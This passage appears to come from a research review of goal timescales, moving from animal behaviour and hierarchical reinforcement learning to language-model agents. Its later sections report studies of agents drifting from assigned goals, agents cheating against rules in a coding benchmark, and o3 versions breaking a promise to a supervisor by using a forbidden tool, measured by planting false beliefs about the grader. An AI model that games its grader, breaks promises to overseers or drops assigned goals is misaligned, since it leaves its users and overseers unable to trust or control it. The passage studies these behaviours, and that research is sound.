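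The slowest pattern was a switch between cruising, with few turns, and wandering, with many. In a lit arena, a typical spell of cruising lasted 5.8 seconds and a typical spell of wandering 1.2 seconds. In darkness, the typical spells were 4.0 seconds for cruising and 8.4 seconds for wandering. A few slow patterns were well separated from the faster ones, unlike in Alba and colleagues' results, although the lag in the model had been chosen to make the slow patterns stand out. The durations of cruising and wandering still varied too widely for one value to describe either well.

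The surroundings explained only part of the variation. When the researchers used a fish's behaviour to guess which condition it was in, they were right about half the time. Exposure to prey made a particularly large difference, whether during the recording or earlier in life. Sridhar and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to motivational states that can override the immediate surroundings. A fish that searches a small area thoroughly may be looking for food, or it may have acquired a lasting habit of turning more often.

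### Nested rhythms in the nervous system of a worm

A hierarchy in behaviour does not guarantee a hierarchy in the brain. In birdsong, for example, notes are grouped into larger units, but recordings of neurons suggest that a single chain of activity produces them in order. Mazzucato explains that a chain needs only one controller to link its actions but may be easy to disrupt, while a hierarchy tolerates errors better but needs controllers at several levels.

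Kaplan, Salazar Thula and colleagues (2020), in *Nested Neuronal Dynamics Orchestrate a Behavioral Hierarchy across Timescales*, looked for nested timescales in the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm alternates between crawling forwards and backwards in a cycle of roughly 20 seconds. To crawl forwards, it sends a bend along its body about once every two seconds. It also makes quick bends of the head, called head-casts, about once a second. The head-casts happened only during forward crawling and began only at certain points in the slower cycle of body bends. The timescales are therefore strictly nested, although the two fastest differ only by a factor of two.

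The researchers then recorded the activity of neurons in worms that could not move. The same relationships between fast and slow activity appeared, although the fast rhythms ran about ten times slower than in moving worms. This rules out the possibility that the nesting comes from the mechanics of the moving body or from changes in what the worm senses as it travels, which recordings of behaviour alone could not have done.

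Silencing a group of head neurons called SMD greatly reduced head-casts but left the rhythm of the body bends unchanged. Silencing a different neuron slowed the body bends, which gave the worm longer opportunities for head-casts and made them more frequent. Speeding up the bends made head-casts rarer. The slower rhythm therefore controls the faster one, and not the other way round.

Lower levels did influence higher ones elsewhere in the hierarchy. Silencing SMD also made backward crawling last longer, because these neurons help to end it while it is under way. The same neurons therefore take part in all three timescales. Kaplan and colleagues describe a hierarchy of nervous system states rather than of separate components that each occupy one level.

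This is some of the best evidence for nested timescales in any animal, but none of the three levels is obviously a goal. A worm may crawl forwards to reach food, to escape or to explore. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that strict nesting is useful mainly because it prevents conflicting commands to the same parts of the body. They also found that, over a longer timescale, a worm on food alternates between roaming widely and dwelling in one place. These longer states look more like goals, but the nesting is less strict. The worm uses the same movements in both states in different proportions, much as the coding agent debugs and profiles under both of its goals.

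### Behavioural states in mice

Mouse behaviour has a similar structure. *Spontaneous behavior is a succession of self-directed tasks* (Weinreb, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) models the behaviour of freely exploring mice on two levels. The lower level consists of syllables, which are short, recurring movements such as a turn or a rear onto the hind legs. The upper level consists of hidden states, each with its own transition probabilities between syllables. A mouse can use any syllable in any state, so only the order and frequency of the syllables reveal which state it is in. Grouping the syllables, as Berman and colleagues did with the flies' actions, could easily miss such states.

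The model that Vastola and Rajan analysed has five hidden states, which cover grooming, two kinds of exploratory movement, local investigation and social contact. As the eigenvalue theory predicts, most of its timescales come from transitions between syllables within each state, but the slowest come from switches between states. This evidence is weaker than it might seem because the model was designed with an upper level, which would tend to capture slow changes of any origin. Vastola and Rajan also warn that the results of this kind of analysis depend heavily on how finely researchers divide behaviour.

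According to Datta Lab's *Why is my mouse doing that?* (2026), an account by the group behind the model, the states last from seconds to minutes. Each corresponds to something the mouse can do with its surroundings or with itself, such as following a wall, exploring the floor or grooming. Putting new objects in the arena added a couple of new states. If the states are aims at all, their duration makes them look more like subgoals than a top-level goal.

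The recordings of brain activity are the strongest support for the idea that these states are aims. Weinreb and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex, which helps to organize behaviour around goals in trained tasks, represents which state a mouse is in more strongly than the details of its movements. For example, while a mouse runs along a wall, activity there mainly reflects the mouse's position and movement relative to the wall. When the state changes, that information fades and the region represents whatever matters in the new state. *From syllables to states* (2026), a commentary on the study, contrasts the prefrontal cortex with the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region that controls the order of actions.

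Weinreb (2025) reported in *Prefrontal cortex represents spontaneous behavior as a succession of tasks* that damage to the prefrontal cortex made the states less distinct and shortened the timescales of behaviour. This is evidence that the region helps to maintain the slow states rather than merely reflecting them.

Datta Lab acknowledges it can't directly prove that the states are self-directed tasks, because that would require inferring what a behaviour means to the animal. A mouse that runs along a wall needs to know where the wall is, whether it is looking for a way out, staying close to cover or just running. Its brain activity can show what information the behaviour uses, but that information could serve several purposes.

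### Hunger, arousal and goals

Hunger can last for hours and affect almost everything an animal does, so it would produce the kind of long memory found in all these recordings. It could do this by giving the animal the goal of finding food, or by making it walk more and rest less. Arousal is even less likely to be a goal, since it can speed up many different activities without favouring any particular result. A decay curve would look the same in each case, and a recording of a neuron that fires more in hungry animals would not distinguish between them either.

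Even when a need leads to a goal, the two can have different timescales. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty a free choice between food and water at equal distances. The mice pursued one for a while and then switched to the other at random times. Both needs were present throughout, so someone who took the slowest internal state to be the current goal would have been wrong about what the mouse was trying to get for much of the experiment.

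Neural data can at least narrow the possibilities. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated flies on 20 objectives, none involving an outside reward. Some objectives rewarded a fly for observations it could not predict, others for varied experiences, and others for gaining control over what it sensed. All the flies had the same body and chose one of seven movements, such as going forward, turning left or grooming, every tenth of a second.

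Neither average movement nor the predictability of behaviour was enough to identify the objective that best matched real flies, so the researchers added a test based on brain recordings. In real flies, activity in one small brain region weakly predicts whether the fly will turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. Several of the simulated flies developed internal activity that also predicted their turns. An objective called DIAYN was the best overall match for both behaviour and internal activity. It rewards an agent for learning varied skills that an observer could tell apart using what the agent senses.

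This shows that internal activity can distinguish between objectives that produce similar behaviour. Flies may not have the winning objective, though, since the comparison covered only 20 candidates and another might fit better. DIAYN did better partly because its skills differed in how often they turned left or right, much as nine real flies did. Bialek and Shaevitz's results suggest some caution about the differences between flies, because long memory can make them seem larger than they are.

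Evidence for a goal is more direct when the experimenter sets the goal. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* describes animals that navigated under one pattern of goals, then a different one, and then the first again. A trained program could identify the current pattern from two-second samples of activity in the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and a region that connects them. It worked both when the animals were moving and when they were still, so the activity did not depend on the movements that the goal called for. The return to the first pattern also helps to exclude steady drift, which would have made the last block of trials look least like the first. To test whether the activity represents a goal or some other difference between the blocks, an experimenter could close off the animal's usual route and see whether the same activity accompanies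 a new route to the same place.

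## Experiments on trained networks whose subgoals are known

Researchers who train a network can choose the subgoals that generate its training data, withhold the labels, and check any structure they recover against the true one. They can't do this with wild animals such as meerkats. The method has worked well for subgoals, but researchers have rarely used it to test for a top-level goal.

### Options that shrink to one step

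In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) let an agent learn its options, including their stopping rules, from reward alone. The programmer chose only the number of options. In each state, training compares Q, the reward the agent can expect if it continues with its current option, with V, the reward it can expect if it chooses an option again. Training makes the option more likely to end in that state if Q is lower than V, and less likely if Q is higher, in which case the option lasts longer, as *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains.

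In the grid of four rooms, the learned options tended to end near doorways, although nobody had specified doorways as subgoals. In Atari games, however, the options became shorter during training. Bacon and colleagues had expected this, because an agent can solve any Markov decision process with single actions. Comparing an option's value, Q, with the value of choosing afresh, V, also favors shorter options. If the agent always picks the best option when it chooses afresh, V equals the value of that option. Q − V then can't be above zero for any option, so training can make options more likely to end but never less likely.

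They solved this by adding 0.01 to the difference. If the current option is worth 0.995 and the best one 1.000, the difference changes from −0.005 to +0.005, and training lengthens the option instead of shortening it. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a later version called a deliberation cost, which is how much better a new option must be before it replaces the current one. In both versions, the length of an option depends partly on a number the programmer picked.

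*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) points out that options are useless if they end at every step, but an observer might not notice that they do. An agent that chooses "go to the north door" again at every step can walk the same path as one that chooses it once, so the decay curves of their actions would be identical. A subgoal can therefore last many steps in an agent's behaviour even if the agent's options don't.

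Subgoals can also take less time to reach because the agent improves. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, studied agents whose upper level sets subgoals for a lower level. If the lower level gets more reward for arriving sooner, it becomes faster with practice, which disrupts any timing the upper level has learned, such as when to swing at a moving ball. In their design, the upper level receives a small penalty for each subgoal it issues and also sets when the lower level should reach it. Without such a timing rule, an observer could measure a different subgoal timescale at each stage of training.

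### Segments that never end

In *CompILE*, Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to recover subgoals from recordings of skilled behaviour. Their program cuts a recording into segments, summarizes each segment with a code, and learns to reproduce the segment's actions from the code and the states. It could reproduce the actions by making every step its own segment, with a code for each action, or by making the whole recording one segment, with one code for all the actions. To discourage both failures, Kipf and colleagues biased the program toward segments close to a length they chose.

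In one test, a simulated arm touched three coloured targets in a set order. The program's boundaries had an F1 score of 74%. This score is high only if the program finds most of the true boundaries and most of its proposed boundaries are real. A simpler method, which placed a boundary wherever the next action was surprising, scored 39%. When the researchers also labelled each segment's target during training, the program scored 99.7%. In all of these tests, the researchers gave the program the number of segments.

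The program found nearly all the boundaries between subgoals in a grid world where an agent picked up objects. But its codes mostly represented an object's location, whereas the true tasks specified a type of object. If the only tree is in the top left corner, "go to the tree" and "go to the top left corner" begin and end at the same moments. A program can therefore find exactly when a subgoal starts and ends but still misidentify it.

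### Subgoals in a network that predicts actions

The most informative experiments are in Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. Their grid world had 49 cells, including four walls and eight coloured cells, and the agent had to visit colours in a set order. The colours came in four fixed pairs, and visiting both cells of a pair in order counted as one subgoal. Their other environment had a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that controlled the forces at its eight joints to move. This environment had four colours, and each was a subgoal. Every training task in both consisted of three subgoals in a row.

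The researchers recorded expert agents doing 16 such tasks in each environment. They then trained a network to predict the expert's next action, and usually its next observation, from everything that had happened so far. The recordings did not include rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels.

To test whether the grid-world network had nevertheless learned about subgoals, they trained linear decoders to identify the expert's current subgoal from the network's internal activity. A linear decoder only takes weighted sums of the activity, so it can do little computation of its own. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing.

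An accuracy of 50% is better than it sounds, because the network receives information only about the past, and the first few steps towards a red cell are often the same as the first few towards a green one. The decoders assigned the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent got closer to it.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used this activity to control behaviour. For each subgoal, they trained a matrix U that changes the activity e at one layer to e + Ue. When they inserted the matrices near the middle of the network and switched them on in the right order, the network had a high success rate on longer tasks with subgoals in orders it had never seen.

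### A gate that opens when the subgoal changes

The researchers had used the true labels to train those matrices and to decide when to switch them on. They next built a controller that had to work out both from unlabelled recordings. At each step t, it proposes a code z̃_t and sets a gate β_t between 0 and 1. The code it actually uses is

z_t = β_t·z̃_t + (1 − β_t)·z_{t−1}.

A gate of 0 keeps the previous code, and a gate of 1 replaces it with the new proposal. If the gate stayed at 0.1, the code would be a running blend of proposals, and each one's influence would fade as 0.9^τ after τ steps. Another part of the controller turns the code into a matrix U, which changes the activity of the original network, whose weights are now frozen. The gate uses only the past, but during training the proposals draw on the whole recording, including the future, because an expert's early steps may not reveal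 its subgoal.

Training minimizes the error in predicting actions plus α times a penalty on the information in the codes. The gate learned to stay near 0 most of the time and to jump close to 1 when the expert's subgoal changed, although nothing in this objective directly rewards it for opening rarely. In the grid world, it stayed shut between the two cells of a pair. The second cell always follows the first, so the expert needs no new goal information there, and the second cell wouldn't count as a new subgoal under van Dijk and colleagues' definition either.

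Kobayashi and colleagues call the match with the true subgoal changes in the ant environment "essentially perfect". They show three example runs from each environment and, when comparing values of α, checked by hand whether the gate followed the subgoals. A score like Kipf and colleagues' would have been stronger evidence. The controller also worked best on clean recordings of nearly optimal behaviour, which are rare in real logs.

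The codes had some of the same effect in new situations. The researchers collected codes that were active when the ant reached a particular colour, and switched them on partway through runs with different layouts. In one test, this raised the ant's success at reaching the chosen colour from 23% to 36%. In another, success at going from colour 0 to colour 1, an order absent from the training data, rose from 10% to 24%. The gains are modest, but the codes came from random samples, and some of the ants were already heading elsewhere.

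The codes were much more useful for learning a new task. The grid-world task had six subgoals and the ant's had four, and the agent earned a reward only for completing the whole sequence. Choosing actions at random from the trained network's predictions would succeed about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed. A new policy that chose codes and let the gate determine when to choose the next one reached a high success rate. A version whose gate was open at every step started with a relatively high success rate but failed to improve, so learning depended on holding a code over time as well as on having useful codes.

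### The collapse to a single switch

The gate followed the subgoals only when the original network was frozen. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the network and the controller together, the gate opened once at the start of the run and then stayed shut at most values of α. This happened in the ant environment even though the network started from its pretrained weights. Agents that used the jointly trained version also almost never succeeded at the new tasks.

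This is the same failure as the single long segment that Kipf and colleagues tried to prevent. The information penalty probably encourages it. If the 16 tasks are equally common, a single code needs 4 bits to identify a whole task. Separate codes for the three subgoals need 6 bits, 2 for each choice among four, if a code such as "go to blue" means the same thing whatever came before. The penalty treats successive codes as independent, so it is no lower when one subgoal makes some others more likely to come next.

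One code for the whole run therefore requires less information, provided that the network can produce all three subgoals from it. A network that trains with the controller can learn to do this. A frozen network can respond to codes only as its earlier training prepared it to, and Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that this training had already organized its activity around subgoals. With the frozen network, the predictions improved greatly for a small increase in information at the point where the gate began to follow the subgoals, so a wide range of α led to the same solution.

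The same recordings can thus produce a code that changes with every subgoal or one that never changes, depending on how the researchers train the system. The paper does not report what the unchanging code contained, but if it identified all three subgoals, it would be closer to a top-level goal than any code in the frozen version. Neither version had nested timescales, because neither had a slow code that governed a fast one.

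### Holding times that the designer chooses

Kobayashi and colleagues let the gate learn how long to hold a code, whereas Chadha (2026) set the holding time by hand in *When to Re-Plan*. She started with a network that solves coloured-grid puzzles using a slow module and a fast module. Every P internal steps, which are rounds of computation and not actions in an environment, the slow module issues a subgoal. The subgoal is a direction in which the fast module's internal state should move, and a penalty with weight λ encourages the fast module to follow it.

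Chadha measured language-modelling loss, which is lower when the network predicts the symbols of the answer better. The loss was 1.640 without subgoals. It was 1.674 when each subgoal was held for one step, 1.638 for two steps and 1.544 for three. It stayed between 1.544 and 1.590 for three to eight steps. She concludes that subgoals help only if they last long enough.

The evidence for this is weaker than those figures suggest. Five runs with a three-step hold averaged a loss of 1.595, with a range of 1.540 to 1.662. The 1.544 was therefore close to the best run, and the worst run did worse than the network without subgoals. All of these losses are on training data. On unseen puzzles, the loss was 2.308 with subgoals and 2.316 without.

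The comparison also changes the weight of the penalty, because the training objective sums the penalty over all the holding periods. Halving the holding time roughly doubles the number of periods, and therefore the penalty's weight. Chadha separately varied λ with the holding time fixed at four steps, which allows a rough check.

| Steps held (P) | λ | Penalty weight per step (λ/P) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
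| No subgoals | – | – | 1.640 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 1.674 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1.638 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 1.636 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 1.544 |

The two settings with the same weight per step had almost the same loss, although one held subgoals for twice as long. The network again did worse than with no subgoals when it used a four-step hold and a λ of 0.20, which gives the same weight per step as the one-step hold. An excessive penalty could therefore explain why short holds did badly. The slow module typically updated only every second step, so even with a one-step hold the fast module would usually have received the same direction twice in a row.

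The learned directions did affect the network. In a separate comparison with λ at 0.10, they raised the loss from 1.227 to 1.327, while random directions raised it only to 1.230. But whatever the best value of P turns out to be, an observer who found a three-step timescale in this network's subgoals would only have recovered the value Chadha set.

Zheng and colleagues, too, chose the timescales in their basketball network. They recognized that the part responsible for aims and the part responsible for movements could still end up making identical predictions. Starting by training the parts separately appeared to keep the timescales apart.

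### Whether any network represented the whole task

Finding subgoal boundaries shows that a network has information that lasts about as long as a subgoal and changes when the subgoal does. For its goal information to be nested, the network would also need information that outlasts each subgoal and influences which one comes next. In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, the whole task sequence serves as the top-level goal. They decoded only the current subgoal and did not try to decode the whole sequence.

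Their training data would have made this hard to test anyway. The grid world has four subgoals, called A, B, C and D here. The list of training tasks follows a simple rule.

| Current subgoal | Possible next subgoals |
|---|---|
| A | C or D |
| B | A or D |
| C | A or B |
| D | B or C |

A sequence of three subgoals can start in four ways and continue in two ways at each step, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 sequences. These are the 16 training tasks, and the ant's tasks have the same structure. If the tasks are equally common, an agent with no plan that chose between the two possible next subgoals with equal probability would produce the same sequences with the same frequencies. Neighbouring subgoals share 1 bit of information, and the first and last share half a bit, but once an observer knows the middle subgoal, also knowing the first doesn't help predict the last.

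While the expert is pursuing the middle subgoal, no decoder could correctly predict the last subgoal more than 50% of the time. By the end of the run, a decoder might identify the whole task, but only because the network had stored where the expert had been.

The new reinforcement-learning task doesn't solve this problem. The subgoals in the grid world always came in the order A, B, C, D, A, B, so each had only one possible successor, and a policy could choose the next subgoal correctly based only on the last one completed. The agent never had to choose between tasks, so its top-level goal had no variation to decode.

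A language model that receives its whole task in a prompt has information that outlasts each subgoal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of two to four operations to program in order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) whose output represented the next operation. The researchers could get a correct description of that operation from this output about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line of code, and about 90% of the time at the indentation of the new line, three tokens (short pieces of text) before the operation began. When they copied the output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++.

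The representation lasted while the model wrote the operation and weakened towards the end, much like the short-lived trace expected of a subgoal. However, this kind of network can't carry a state forward through a long stretch of text, because each transfer to a later token uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead repeatedly attends to the task in the prompt and compares it with the code written so far. To support this, they changed what the heads read from the task description while the model was partway through an operation, and it switched to a different operation. They report that the same intervention works at several levels of the goal hierarchy.

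This comes closer to testing nested goal information than finding boundaries does, because the researchers changed the source of the long-lasting information and saw the short-lived subgoal change. But the researchers supplied the long-lasting part as text, so its persistence is weak evidence about whether a network would maintain a top-level goal without a written reminder. The prompt also influences the code through routes other than the 122 heads, since the model could still write most of the operations when the researchers stopped those heads from reading the task. It did much worse only when they blocked a larger set of 250.

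Decoding future actions is a poor substitute for decoding a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this on a language model navigating a grid. Its best decoders predicted the next move 66% of the time, but all of the next five moves only 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Much of that drop is unavoidable, since a decoder with an independent 66% chance of getting each move right would get all five right only 13% of the time. An agent may also have several equally good routes to its destination, so even a decoder that identified the destination correctly could get the moves wrong.

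A small change to Kobayashi and colleagues' training data would allow a better test. Four of the 16 tasks have C as the middle subgoal: A–C–A, A–C–B, D–C–A and D–C–B. The researchers could keep only A–C–A and D–C–B, and halve the tasks with each other middle subgoal in the same way. C would still be followed by A or B equally often, but the subgoal before C would now determine which. To predict what comes after C, the network would therefore need to retain one bit of information about the previous subgoal while the expert was heading for C.

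The researchers could train a decoder to predict the last subgoal while the expert is still heading for C. The original 16 tasks would serve as a control, since the decoder should do no better than 50% on them. The researchers could then let the network choose the actions itself and, while it is heading for C, change the bit that encodes the last subgoal, either in the network's current activity or in the earlier activity it reads from. If the bit acts as a top-level goal, the agent should still finish C and then go to B instead of A.

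## Tests of whether language-model agents keep their assigned goal

The agent in the two-level model carried its goal as a hidden state that flipped with a small probability at each step. A language-model agent usually receives its goal as text, in the user's request or a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set up the agent). This text sits at the start of the context, which is everything the model reads before choosing its next action. The model rereads the context at every step, so the goal can be as available at step 1,000 as at step 1.

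The agent can still lose its goal in two ways. The request may stay in the context but gradually lose influence as what the agent reads and does pulls it in another direction. Or the software around the model may remove the request when shortening the context, which could end the request's influence between one step and the next.

### Losing a goal when the context gets shorter

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long tasks exceed that limit. Agents usually handle this through compaction, in which the agent pauses, a language model summarizes the context, and the agent continues from the summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long runs that usually happens well before the context is full. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that later steps no longer give the model whatever the summary left out. Some agents compact at fixed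 intervals, which according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) often means in the middle of an active subgoal. Compaction can therefore cut a subgoal short or remove the top-level goal from the context.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what compaction summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild a command-line program that they could run but whose code they could not see. The instructions included three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. These rules appeared only in the first message, so after a compaction the agent could see them only if the summary repeated them. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the researchers had prompted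 for summaries that kept constraints.

The main goal survived much better. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores hardly changed whether compaction happened at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, although an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse on one benchmark when compaction happened earlier. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its objective and progress by rereading its own files, whereas the rules existed only in the compacted context. They found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where the summaries lost 6% of users' feature requests but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. A top-level goal may therefore not have a single decay time, because some parts can vanish early while others last for the whole run.

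The rise from 0.92 to 2.65 missing rules per summary may exaggerate how steadily any one agent loses them. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 rules on average, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6's. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, so the late summaries probably came mostly from the models that dropped the most rules. The missing rules also don't explain when agents started to cheat, because in these runs they did so before the first compaction.

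Averaging over runs can make an abrupt loss look gradual. Suppose the coding agent never changes its goal, but each compaction has a 20% chance of removing that goal, after which the agent picks debugging and profiling equally often. In any one run, each choice carries 0.278 bits of information about the assigned goal until the loss and none afterwards. An observer who pools many runs sees a smooth decline.

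| Compactions so far | Runs that still have the goal | Goal information per choice, runs pooled, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.278 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.069 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.003 |

The observer could reveal the sudden drop by reading the summaries to find which compaction removed the goal, then lining up the runs at that compaction instead of at their first step.

Another solution is to keep the goal outside the context. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that worked for ten days to reproduce a published machine-learning result, with a person checking in once a day. It had seven levels, from tool calls that take seconds to a goal that lasts a week, and each level kept a short file summarizing the level below. The agent resumed from these files after 47 context resets and reproduced the result. It was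 only one run, but it shows that a goal can outlast any single context. An observer might well find nested timescales in the run's record, but the designers would have chosen them, just as Chadha set the holding times by hand.

### Returning to the main goal after a temporary one

An agent may also stop following instructions that are still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of goal drift, an agent's departure over time from its original goal, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as managers of a simulated investment fund. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent usually had money to invest. The fastest-growing stocks belonged to companies with high carbon emissions, so an agent could not both maximize profits and minimize emissions.

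In one set of tests, the agent had a single goal for 30 steps while it received news articles and emails favoring the opposite goal. On a scale where 1 is complete drift, the models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when their goal was to minimize emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to maximize profits. Telling the agent in the prompt that this was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

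The goal-switching tests are closer to a hierarchy of goals. The agent's main goal was to minimize emissions, but it first had to maximize profits until the fund managed $5 billion, which would let it make larger environmental investments. It had to check for itself whether the fund had reached that threshold, then switch to minimizing emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens), and the researchers scored the ten steps that followed.

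The researchers compared each agent with one that had pursued only the main goal from the start. Drift through action is how much smaller a share of its available money the tested agent invested in low-emission stocks than the comparison agent did. If the comparison agent invested 80% this way and the tested agent 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is how much larger a share of the tested agent's final portfolio was still in high-emission stocks. For both scores, the researchers counted any difference in the other direction as zero before averaging 20 runs, so random variation alone could produce a small positive average.

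All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks almost every time, but became worse at selling the old ones as the profit phase got longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, and only a little through inaction in the hardest tests. At the end of the tests that combined goal switching with pressure towards profit, the researchers also asked each agent to state its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the competing goal, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs.

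These results can be read as measurements of information about a subgoal persisting after the subgoal has served its purpose. Profit should have stopped guiding the agent's choices at the threshold, but most of the models' later choices still depended on it. This reading goes beyond that of Arike and colleagues, who present the tests as early evidence about whether an agent might adopt an instrumental goal permanently and don't measure mutual information or compare timescales. If this reading is right, the two-level model is incomplete, because in that model an option has no influence on the next choice once it ends, however long it lasted. In these tests, a longer temporary phase led to more drift.

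Drift through inaction is weaker evidence for this reading because the portfolio preserves past choices. An agent that stopped pursuing the profit goal at the threshold, but never sold anything, would still own the old stocks, and its score would rise with the length of the profit phase. Suppose it invests the same amount every quarter, prices stay constant, and it buys only low-emission stocks in the ten quarters after the threshold. High-emission stocks would then make up 62% of the portfolio if the profit phase had lasted 16 quarters and 76% if it had lasted 32, although the agent behaved identically after the threshold in both cases. Drift through action mostly avoids this problem because it depends on new investments.

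Arike and colleagues tested whether the drift came from the amount of text between the instructions and the later choices. They replaced the profit phase with a message of equal length that repeated a single token, and nearly all drift scores were much lower. Next they kept the user's messages from that phase but replaced the agent's responses with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random responses, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive because most correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

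If copying is the main cause, lag in steps is a poor measure of an old subgoal's remaining influence. The number of earlier actions that served the subgoal would matter more. The same was true of the agent that made each choice by copying one of its previous choices at random.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models do much better in the original pressure test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B to maximize profits, and pressured them against that goal for 30 steps. None of the newer models drifted, apart from minor fluctuations.

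The researchers then had these models continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Versions that reason at length before acting resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All of these runs continued the same 30-step record, so a different record might have given different results.

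Menon and colleagues also repeated the goal-switching test with the goals reversed, making minimizing emissions the temporary goal and maximizing profits the main one. GPT-4o mini completed the temporary phase and the next ten steps, and a newer model then took over for ten more. After a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within its ten steps. Most of the other models recognized the right goal and spent new money on profitable stocks, but kept the environmental stocks bought earlier. The drift score in this test depends on the whole portfolio, so a longer temporary phase would raise the score even for an agent that made only correct purchases.

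Some of the apparent drift may also come from unclear instructions. In one comparison, GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when explicitly told that the budget it had to use included the stocks it already held.

Inherited drift helps show where subgoal information can persist. The newer model had never pursued the temporary goal, so any influence must have reached it through the record or the portfolio. An observer who saw only the combined list of actions might wrongly conclude that a single agent had kept the same goal throughout. This interpretation again goes beyond that of Menon and colleagues, who measured how well agents resist drift, not how long subgoal information lasts.

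In another test, a model maximized profits for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make minimizing emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did well. An agent can therefore keep pursuing a goal after it has been removed from the system prompt. The pressure after the change also favoured profit, though, so the agents' earlier behaviour was not the only influence.

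Inherited drift was less common in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite receiving messages in favor of treating the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that recovery was easier because the task was simple. A waiting list may also retain less of the earlier agent's decisions than a portfolio does, since an agent can reorder the whole list at any step.

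### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The trading tests work because an agent seeking profit would choose different stocks from one seeking low emissions. Other pairs of aims may lead to the same behaviour in every ordinary situation. In reinforcement learning, for example, a grader, usually an automated process, scores a language model's work. The model might come to aim at what its users or developers want, or at a high score. Both aims produce the same actions as long as the grader rewards what those people want. The two aims then belong to what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the same behaviour class, and no decay curve could distinguish them, however long the record.

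Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models false beliefs to distinguish the aim of pleasing the grader from the aim of pleasing users. They trained two copies of a model on about 9,200 artificial documents each, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. If the model aims to please the grader, each copy should write in the style it was trained to believe the grader prefers, so the two copies should write in different styles.

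Changing only the belief about the grader would not be enough, because a model might infer that users want the same thing, as the researchers saw in early tests. They trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, partly because a model might recognize a stated preference as a test and act accordingly.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each model's aim. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to weaknesses in that model's training, which is plausible but leaves some doubt about how well the method detects a weak aim.

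They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the job.

| Belief from the documents | Early version breaks promise | Late version breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
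| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

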